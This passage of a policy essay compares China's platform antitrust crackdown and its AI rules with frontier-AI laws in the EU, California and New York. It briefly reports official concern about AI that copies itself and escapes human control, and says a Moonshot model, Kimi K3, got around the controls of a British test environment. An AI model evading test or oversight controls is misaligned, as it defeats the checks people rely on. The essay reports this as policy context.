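If the big platforms had been keeping newcomers out, restraining those platforms should have led to more start-ups. Rong and colleagues tested this and summarised the published results in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. They studied China's Anti-Monopoly Guidelines for the Platform Economy, which took effect on 7 February 2021 and restricted practices including forced exclusivity, discriminatory pricing and some acquisitions. They compared 41 industries where six big platforms were already prominent, including online games, payments and logistics, with 127 other industries.

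Rong and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the other industries from the change in the exposed ones to remove the effect of anything that hit them all equally. After the guidelines, monthly investments in the exposed industries fell 22.66% relative to the other industries, and the number of new companies fell 17.37%. The researchers left out investments by the six platforms themselves, so the drop wasn't just the platforms withdrawing their own money. Seed funding and other early investment fell most, and founders who started companies tended to avoid business models like the platforms'.

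Those percentages can give the wrong impression of what happened to investment. The 2023 working paper, whose estimates were slightly larger (about 27% and 19%), gives the averages for an industry in a month:

| | Year before the guidelines | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −10% |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +35% |
| New companies, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −51% |
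| New companies, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −33% |

Investment in the exposed industries fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant. Most of the gap came from an investment boom in other industries. This fits Creemers's observation that venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. If some investors moved their money from the exposed industries to the others, the method counts that money twice, once as a loss and once as a gain in the comparison group. The number of new companies fell everywhere, but more so in the exposed industries.

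Rong and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. In July 2021 China severely restricted private tutoring, which destroyed much of the online education business. Leaving out six education industries barely changed the estimate for investment, though it reduced the estimate for new companies from about 19% to 15%. The results were also similar when they compared the exposed industries only with the most similar ones. The timing also supports their explanation. Investment in the exposed industries fell behind in the month the guidelines took effect, but not in the three months after the halt to Ant's listing.

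The study could not separate the effects of the guidelines from those of everything else that hit online consumer businesses in 2021, including the investigation of Didi, new data laws and US threats to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. The comparison year also began in February 2020, when pandemic lockdowns were pushing people online, which may have made it an unusually good year for these industries. The data end in January 2022, so they don't show whether start-ups returned once the government relented. Still, the study is good evidence against the hope that restraining the giants would quickly bring in newcomers. It is weaker evidence for Zhang's claim that incumbents became more entrenched, since it measured investment and new companies, not market shares.

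### Data security and state authority

Data security is the hardest aim to judge from outside. The Cyberspace Administration fined Didi more than $1 billion but did not fully explain the company's offences, citing national security. The Trivium analyst thought the decision raised more questions than it answered. China also passed laws on data security and personal information, but it had begun drafting them in 2018 and would probably have passed them without the crackdown. By January 2023 Didi was accepting new customers again, and the public had little way of knowing whether their travel records were any safer.

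The state's authority over the companies grew. Government funds and state companies took "golden shares" in important subsidiaries. These stakes can give the state a board seat and a say over content. Officials had first discussed such shares in 2015 for the opposite purpose, to let the state give up its majority in some of its own companies without losing all control. Companies also followed the leadership's preference for "hard" technology over shopping and games. Alibaba and Baidu, for example, invested more in chip design and AI.

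China's experience is strong evidence that a government can subdue companies after they have become powerful, but it does not show that the government prevented the harm or chose the right remedy. For example, a golden share may give officials influence over what a video app shows, but it does not repay people who lost their savings.

The remedies seem to have worked best where regulators could name a specific practice and explain its harm, as with lenders that risked almost none of their own money. They worked less well against what the leadership called the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any successful company. According to the Trivium analyst, how to contain it was still unresolved more than two years after the campaign began.

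### The price investors paid

Share prices fell for several reasons, so the crackdown did not necessarily cause the whole $1 trillion loss. Zhang told Tech Policy Press that Alibaba lost over 75% of its market value. Zhao reports in *Regulating big tech in China* that a Nasdaq index of Chinese internet companies dropped 52.2% between 17 February 2021 and 15 March 2022. During those 13 months, investors also worried about China's property slump, the pandemic and American threats to delist Chinese companies. The fall in value was also not entirely a loss to society. If a platform's shares fall because it can no longer squeeze its merchants, the merchants gain at least part of what the shareholders lose.

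Zhao, an economist at City University of Hong Kong, tried to isolate the effect of antitrust action by comparing the company's shares with a market index in the days around each announcement. Alibaba's shares fell about 15% relative to the index when the regulator announced its investigation in December 2020. Over seven days, the fall that the market's movements don't explain was 8.5%. This method largely excludes slow-moving causes such as the property slump, but not other news about the same company. That same week, for example, regulators also ordered an overhaul of Ant, in which Alibaba owned about a third.

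The announcement of the investigation hurt Alibaba far more than the fine did. Zhang estimates that the one-sentence notice on the regulator's website cut Alibaba's market value by more than $100 billion in a day, over 35 times the eventual fine. When the fine came, the shares rose 7%, apparently because investors had feared worse. Zhang believes the regulator intended the damage, because it had not announced investigations this way before.

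By contrast, Zhao found that American and European investigations of US platforms had almost no effect on share prices until the outcome was known. Zhao attributes the difference to slower procedures and less certain results in the US and Europe. A Chinese regulator can therefore punish a company by opening an investigation, before proving anything. This makes late action quick and frightening, but an innocent company would suffer the same loss.

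Zhao also reports that shares in Alibaba's competitors, including JD.com and Pinduoduo, rose after the announcement. (The minus sign in the printed figure appears to be an error.) Investors evidently expected established competitors to benefit from Alibaba's trouble. That is compatible with the decline in start-ups, because JD.com and Pinduoduo already had customers and money, while a new company would have had to raise funds from nervous investors.

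The crackdown also affected workers. An analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group told DigiChina that new hiring at leading ride-hailing, shopping, gaming and social media companies was 50% lower in December 2021 than a year earlier, even though technology companies worldwide were hiring rapidly. That boom makes the pandemic a less likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't separate the crackdown's effect from that of everything else slowing China's economy.

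Zhang argues that the campaign also widened the gap between Chinese and American technology companies by driving away investors and discouraging entrepreneurs. The AI boom was raising American companies' value over the same period, so the gap would probably have grown even without the crackdown.

### The easing

The government began to change course in spring 2022, when lockdowns were hurting the economy. In March officials called for regulation that was "standardized, transparent, and predictable", and in April the Politburo promised to support internet companies, according to ChinaFile's *Is Beijing Changing Tack on Big Tech?* (2022). In May Vice Premier Liu He, whose committee had acted against Ant, spoke of the need "to support the platform economy".

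In January 2023 a senior official said that the clean-up of 14 platform companies' financial businesses was "basically complete". The same month, a professor invited to address the national legislature told its members that traditional ideas of monopoly were out of date and that stifling platforms would hold back the digital economy. China Briefing's *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing ‘Tech Crackdown’* reported that Premier Li Qiang later called for regular communication with the companies and that the state planning agency endorsed their investments. However, the capital requirements, merger reviews and golden shares all remained, so the companies did not regain their old freedom.

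### Enforcement returns in 2026

By mid-2026 regulators were again taking on the platforms, but insisted that this was not another crackdown. Frank Chen (2026), in *'Not a crackdown'*, described the end of a period of restraint and a shift towards more neutral enforcement than in 2021.

In June the market regulator proposed ten rules on food-delivery subsidies, after finding that platforms were using their capital to win market share and pressing merchants to help pay for discounts. The draft would ban that pressure and stop platforms from selling below cost (Yin, 2026, *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*). Platforms would also have to disclose data on their subsidies (Xu, 2026, *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*).

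In 2021 the regulator wanted more competition between platforms, but five years later it was trying to calm a price war. The price war is evidence that the crackdown did not leave every dominant company in food delivery secure. But it favoured companies that could afford to lose money for a long time, and an industry analyst told Yin that subsidies had often squeezed smaller competitors.

In July the market regulator and the commerce ministry published a draft amendment to the e-commerce law, which platform companies had weakened before 2018. *China Moves to Govern the Platform Economy It Built* (Muhammad, 2026) reports that the amendment's twenty provisions would widen a law written mainly for online marketplaces, because online business now also includes payments, logistics and automated shopping agents.

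Later that month the regulator confiscated 1.658 billion yuan of illegal gains from Trip.com and fined it 3.521 billion yuan, for a total of about $765 million. The fine was 7.5% of the company's domestic sales, compared with 4% for Alibaba in 2021. The regulator also ordered Trip.com to refund hotels 122 million yuan (about $18 million) that it had forcibly deducted from them. The company accepted the ruling "sincerely and resolutely" and listed 19 changes it would make.

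The Trip.com case took about six months, and the company received a fuller account of its offence than Didi ever did. Investors still reacted before the regulator announced the penalty. Trip.com's shares fell from a peak of over HK$600 at the start of the year, when the investigation began, to HK$342.60 the day before the announcement.

AsiaOne's *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) reported that in September the regulator's Beijing branch began investigating four more travel-booking companies, including subsidiaries of Alibaba and Meituan, for suspected unfair competition. All four said they were cooperating. The suspicions may prove unfounded, but regulators evidently don't assume that the large fines Alibaba and Meituan received in 2021 reformed them permanently.

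On 2 December 2026 the market regulator set out its antitrust priorities for the next five years, which include stopping platforms from using data and algorithms to suppress competition. From 2021 to 2025 it handled 369 antitrust cases across the economy and completed 3,667 merger reviews, attaching conditions to 19 mergers and prohibiting two, according to 新华网's *“十五五”时期反垄断监管着力点明确* (2026), a report on Xinhua's Chinese site. The low number of prohibitions does not prove leniency, since most mergers are harmless and companies may abandon deals they expect to be blocked. But officials said they still needed to study "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young competitor to stop it growing.

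## Is China leaving AI alone now in order to act later?

China let online lenders open without a licence and wrote strict rules only after many had failed. But a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a check by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator that fined Didi. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had passed, according to the regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). China therefore already regulates AI, though its rules deal with some dangers much more thoroughly than others.

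### Five rules in five years

The regulator began by regulating recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what appears next in a news or video feed. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Sheehan (2024) links the rule to the rise of Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader, threatening the Communist Party's control over what people saw. The rule does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". It requires companies to let staff intervene in lists of hot topics and gives users the right to switch recommendations off. It also protects the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, a provision that grew out of public anger after a 2020 magazine article about food-delivery riders.

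Four more rules followed, each for a particular use of AI:

| Rule | In force from | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | An off switch for users; staff who can intervene in trending lists |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Watermarks on generated content; review of prompts and outputs |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | A security assessment before launch, if the service could sway public opinion |
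| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | A visible label, and a hidden one in the file's data |
| AI companions | July 2026 | No virtual partners for minors; a reminder after two hours of continuous use |

ChatGPT's release sped up China's rule on generative AI. Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that within three months of the release, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. The regulator published a draft rule in April 2023 and the final version in July. Apple also had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

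### What a company must do before launch

A company first determines whether its service could shape public opinion or has what the regulator calls "social mobilization capabilities". A chatbot that discusses any topic with the public is hard to exclude from this category. If the service qualifies, the company carries out a security assessment. Lawyers whom Zhang cites found this assessment stricter than the one for ordinary online services because it requires detailed information and takes considerable time.

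The company must also enter its algorithm in the national registry created by the 2022 rule, providing basic information and its own assessment of the algorithm's security. For the service as a whole, it applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, and the national office completes the filing. Although this is called a filing, the company may not launch without it, and Zhang describes it as a licensing requirement. After launch, the company must display the model's name and filing number to users.

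A company that only builds an app on another firm's approved model has less to do. It registers the app with the local office, and companies had registered 955 apps and features by the end of October. Providers of AI companions face more checks. They must assess security at launch, after major technical changes, and again when the service passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. This resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, except that passing the threshold triggers a review and the service can keep growing in the meantime.

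The 2023 rule exempts anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A university can experiment freely, a bank can run a model for its own staff, and a frontier developer can train its most capable model and use it inside the company without filing anything. The exemption makes sense for a chatbot that might give a politically unacceptable answer, since nobody outside would see it, but it makes less sense for a model that might escape its developer's control, because that could happen before any launch.

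A regulation of April 2026 covers some of this gap. The industry ministry and nine other bodies now require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Experts must also review certain high-risk projects. The first review comes earlier than any launch check, but a company's own committee may do it, and much will depend on standards that official bodies are still writing.

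### Bargaining over the drafts

The generative AI rule became milder between April and July 2023. The draft required developers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no company could promise for text gathered from across the internet. The final version only requires them to take effective measures to improve those qualities, according to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. It also spelled out the exemption for research and internal use. The Cyberspace Administration drafted the rule alone, but six other bodies signed the final text. They included the science ministry, the industry ministry and the state planning agency, which all have to consider economic growth.

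A technical standard that supports the rule also became less strict. An early draft required developers to keep a blacklist of data sources and not to train on anything from them, but later drafts dropped the blacklist.

Chinese companies try to influence AI regulations. Sheehan found that they persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" because "deepfakes" sounded more ominous. The AI companion rule led to a more open argument. Its draft, published in December 2025, would have required companies to get separate consent from users before training models on their conversations. The existing standard allowed such training by default if users could reach the setting to turn it off within four clicks. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm whose commentary ChinAI translated, predicted that AI companies would "collectively raise concerns" about the draft's obligations.

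AI Safety in China compared the final version, published in April 2026, with the draft. The rule now covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, rather than everything "human-like", and it explicitly excludes tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talks about suicide. The final version instead requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A chapter on "service regulation" became one on "service promotion and regulation".

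But protections for children became stricter. The final rule bans virtual partners and family members for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14.

None of this proves that companies wrote the changes. Regulators may have realized on their own that some duties were unworkable, or other ministries may have objected. Still, the result fits Culpepper's account of business power, since industry gained ground on technical provisions and lost it on child protection. It also undermines part of the usual contrast with the West, because Chinese developers bargain over early rules too, even if they cannot fund a senator's opponent. But they seem unable to stop a rule from passing. The generative AI rule took three months from draft to final text and the companion rule less than four, whereas the e-commerce law that the platform companies fought took five years.

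### A signal to grow, or steady rulemaking?

Zhang believes that foreign observers have misread these laws by concentrating on what they forbid. She argues that a government can also use a law to show people what it wants and help them coordinate, which legal scholars call the law's expressive power. After the crackdown on platforms, investors needed to know whether AI was next. Zhang finds that the mild rule on generative AI offers "little protective value to the Chinese public" and sends investors a strong signal that the government favours growth.

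She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European competitors, but warns that regulation may fall so far behind the technology that accidents or even disasters follow. If her "dynamic pyramid" model of the platform crackdown also applies to AI, the industry is now in the lenient part of the cycle, and a harsh correction will come late.

In Sheehan's calmer account, mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies worked out China's AI rules over several years, rather than Xi Jinping issuing them as edicts. They borrowed foreign ideas, such as New York City's requirements for algorithmic transparency. Each rule dealt with one application, and regulators kept the tools that proved useful, especially the algorithm registry. A government that adjusts its rules this often has less need for a large intervention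 later.

Sheehan's account fits content control best. In April 2018, years before any AI rule existed, the authorities had Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores over inappropriate material and made its owner, ByteDance, add human oversight. They blocked ChatGPT almost immediately. Zhang would not dispute this, since she thinks China acted early on AI mainly because it feared losing control over public discourse. In 2024 she argued that China was lenient on other harms, such as discrimination and job losses, which she thought had not yet threatened political stability. The ban on virtual partners for children suggests that protective rules have since become more than a signal, though the softening around it also supports her view.

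Sheehan's model fits catastrophic risk less well. Each of the early rules followed some visible trouble, such as a viral article about delivery riders or a craze for face-swap videos. No equivalent exists for an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon. If the first visible trouble is a disaster, a process that responds to visible trouble will start too late.

Chinese officials know about such risks. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance described a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added that such a system's intelligence might make a sudden leap. It recommends more than 30 measures, including ways to roll a model back to an earlier version, according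 to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But the framework is only advice, so developers risk less by ignoring it than by ignoring the filing rule. A major state-linked think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, AI Safety in China reported.

Zhang's worry about a lag looks justified on catastrophic risk, but the steady rulemaking that Sheehan describes has already created a review process that could be used for such risks. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point, comparing the arrival of a very powerful Chinese model to Anthropic's Mythos. A regulator that already examines public AI services for forbidden content could also test their models for help with cyberattacks or weapons, without waiting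 for a new statute. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026. The benchmark addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are quite different from the risk of biological weapons. Better tests also wouldn't help with a model that never reaches the public, because its developer doesn't have to file it with the regulator.

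### The position in late 2026

China still had no general AI law in early November 2026. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Officials had made similar promises in March and July. Three groups of legal scholars had published model laws by April, and a version from Zhejiang University appeared in October. But two articles in state media in April argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a single law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

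China's legislators have not hurried to regulate AI. One Chinese expert, commenting on the 2025 legislative plans, expected "small, fast, and targeted" rules first and a comprehensive law eventually, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, which showed that legislators were paying attention to it but gave developers no new binding duties, according to the same newsletter.

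China appears to have no binding requirements specifically for frontier models. The closest are joint guidelines from May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines call on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and list "operational loss of control" among the risks. In September, version 3.0 of the safety framework extended its advice to agents and open-source models.

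Officials enforce the rules on content far more actively. Economic Daily's *清理违法违规信息600余万条 中央网信办出手整治AI应用乱象* (2026) describes a campaign that began in April against companies that had skipped the filing process, filtered content badly, or failed to label it. Officials removed millions of items, though their July and September totals conflict. Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that in September the regulator told the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, four of China's leading chatbots, to check how well they blocked material harmful to minors.

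China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) notes that labelling has driven much of this activity. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator penalised two ByteDance video and image-making apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, over missing or faulty labels. In November the regulator announced action against 3,961 accounts that had used AI to impersonate celebrities. The announcement, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), lists offending accounts on WeChat, Douyin and other platforms but doesn't name any developer whose model made the fakes.

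ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu therefore already face enforcement as AI developers, but for the content their products show people. There seems to be no public case of a Chinese developer being punished for a model's dangerous abilities. Possible grounds for such a case arose in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

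Courts may also act after harm occurs. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for deepfakes, cloned voices and AI hallucinations (Mills 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). The guidance, which applies existing laws such as the Civil Code, should help people whose voices have been cloned. This is the kind of ordinary harm that should be left to liability under Shavell's tests.

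### Would the state restrain its own champions?

Before 2020 the Chinese state wanted platform companies to grow, but it wants AI developers to succeed much more than that, and it has more of its own money and plans at stake. Zhang describes it as at once policymaker, investor, supplier and customer. In facial recognition, for example, government agencies bought the technology for policing and transport, and the companies that won the contracts gained access to huge government datasets. Strict rules on facial recognition would have reduced the government's own ability to watch people.

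The sums have grown since. A national AI fund has 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) to invest. At a July press conference, the planning agency's spokesman cited an estimate that China's computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan (about $590 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported. He also promised to speed up the AI law. The agency oversees both the building programme and the legislation, so it has a reason to prefer a law that doesn't slow construction.

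Rivalry with the United States adds to this reluctance. Zhang argues that American restrictions on chip exports further reduced Beijing's interest in strict regulation, because a rule that slows Chinese developers helps their competitors. Chinese models are also useful to the state abroad. Tech Policy Press points out that many leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, which wins goodwill and customers and undercuts the expensive closed models of American companies.

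But rivalry can also lead to stricter regulation. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies because of its contest with Washington. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to companies that put a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad, but not to those that only let foreigners use it online. These would be ex ante rules on some of the country's most favoured companies. Trivium China also sees a "willingness to slow model releases" in Beijing, which it attributes to a belief that the AI race will last a decade. In September China's state security minister warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger the country's critical infrastructure, and officials may come to worry about Chinese models for the same reason.

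The Chinese state's stake in AI probably makes it less willing to act on dangers that are still only predicted. That stake is much less likely to protect a company that the leadership sees as a threat to its own authority, since official goodwill towards Ant disappeared within days of Jack Ma's speech. A later crackdown on AI developers is therefore quite possible, but it would depend on when Chinese leaders felt threatened, which may not be when the public was most at risk.

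Even a quick crackdown might not achieve much against an open-weight model. The authorities could shut down its developer as fast as they removed Didi's apps, but copies of the model would keep running in other countries and on private computers inside China.

The Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models, with controls that vary by risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted that the developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in September. A staged release keeps open the option of withholding a model's parameters, but only until the developer publishes them. Chinese law does not yet clearly give a regulator the power to decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

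## Did the West regulate AI early, and have the early rules held?

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that impose binding duties specifically on developers of frontier models, which China still lacked in late 2026. They acted before any AI catastrophe, but only after the public had taken up ChatGPT and the industry had grown. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a developer doesn't have to meet them until it is large.

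### The reasons lawmakers gave

California's legislators opened both of their main frontier AI bills with findings that justify the bill by citing biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, public trust and the interests of smaller companies. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces four findings in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and sixteen in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). None of the twenty concerns the industry's political power, though Western legislators are usually said to hurry because they expect a richer industry to lobby the rules away later.

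The EU's AI Act has 180 recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which lawmakers explain their reasons. The recitals focus on health, safety, fundamental rights and the danger that differing national rules would split the single market, not on future lobbying.

When lawmakers did argue for acting quickly, they pointed to the technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities leapt ahead. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a similar statement that policymakers "must act with haste" because of the pace of progress. To support its own bill, the New York State Senate cited OpenAI's finding that the company's latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known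 biological threat.

The lesson politicians drew from social media is closer to a fear of lobbying. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Lobbying is one reason Congress did so little about social media, but Blumenthal's stated worry was that the threats would become real before Congress acted.

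People outside government, such as Callander, discuss industry power more openly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of technology companies, holds that these companies already influence AI policy.

The official texts don't support the claim that distrust of lobbyists drove Western rules, even if it would have been a good reason for them. But the omission is weak evidence about what legislators privately thought, because they have little reason to write such distrust into a law they have just negotiated with lobbyists.

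### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use. It would have banned a few uses and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the proposal put almost no duties on the company that built one. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, Time magazine reported in 2023.

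The European Parliament changed its mind because of ChatGPT's success. In June 2023 it voted to impose duties on every developer of a "foundation model", a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. Before release, the developer would have had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

France, Germany and Italy objected that November, when negotiators were close to a deal. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, campaigned against the stricter text. Mistral was about seven months old, had few employees and could not deliver votes, so it would have scored very low on Callander's measures of political power. But the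 French and German governments hoped for a European rival to OpenAI.

The compromise of December 2023 kept the duty to assess and reduce risks, backed by penalties, but only for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of other models mainly have to document them, publish a summary of their training data and respect copyright.

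Independent experts then drafted a code of practice on how to meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies may sign the code or show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

That same month, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose duties took effect in August. But in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment postponing the high-risk duties. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied.

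| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | In force; the Omnibus adds further bans |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force |
| Commission's power to fine their developers | August 2026 | In force |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

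The official reason for the delay, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains, was that lawmakers wanted technical standards to exist before the duties applied. Companies were supposed to prove compliance by following those standards. That is a fair reason, since a company can't easily meet a requirement that nobody has spelled out. It also suited companies that had wanted a delay anyway. The AI Now Institute describes a broader European drift towards deregulation, which it attributes to electoral shifts to the right, security concerns and pressure from the Trump administration.

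Not all the changes have loosened the rules. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also enlarged the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising general-purpose models. The measure Europe abandoned altogether was the AI Liability Directive, a proposed ex post law on compensation for people harmed by AI, which the Commission withdrew in February 2025.

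### California's vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

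An early version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform about as well. The performance test would have covered a dangerous model trained cheaply, but start-ups complained that they couldn't tell whether the law applied to them. Lawmakers dropped the test and exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train.

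A more important change came in August 2024, when lawmakers, largely at Anthropic's suggestion, limited penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general seek penalties from a developer with poor precautions before anyone got hurt. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. The bill still set rules in advance, but its penalties now applied mostly after harm had occurred.

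California's Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. OpenAI opposed it, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress fifteen months earlier that regulation was essential. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for the state's "innovation economy". Anthropic told him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was not certain of this.

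Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he objected to a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to "immense pressure". Newsom then appointed experts to study the question and signed a bill based on their advice a year later, which supports his own account a little. But the industry found that bill much easier to accept, so his signature doesn't settle why he vetoed the first one.

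### How SB 53 shrank

The experts' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to put that approach into practice. In July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed amendments to strengthen the bill, and the middle column below includes them.

| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
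|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has one | No duty |
| Release of a model with catastrophic risk | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Developer explains its decision | Developer summarises its risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
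| Who can update the law's thresholds | A state agency | The attorney general | The legislature |

California's signed law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide what it contains. They may also change it, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require audits, so it relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do.

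A less conspicuous edit narrowed what developers must report. The July version of the bill counted any theft of a model's parameters as a critical safety incident, but the signed law counts a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If spies copied a company's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the company to tell the state until the theft had killed or injured someone, when it might be too late to contain the model.

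The committee's analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the trade group Chamber of Progress as opponents of the July text, and says the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology associations wanted amendments. It is much harder to tell who asked for each edit, but OpenAI made one request publicly. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a narrow version of this, which allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents.

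Some provisions became stricter. The July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50. SB 53 also covers models a company uses only internally, which China's filing rule exempts. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in such use.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still in force that December. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% after that. For the cheapest model it covered, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A company that only just qualifies as large under SB 53 risks a fine of up to 0.2%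 of a year's revenue per violation, whereas China fined Alibaba 4% of its domestic sales.

### New York's last-minute rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and made much of the remaining text similar to California's law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Hochul demanded the change, but it is less clear how much of it companies had asked her for.

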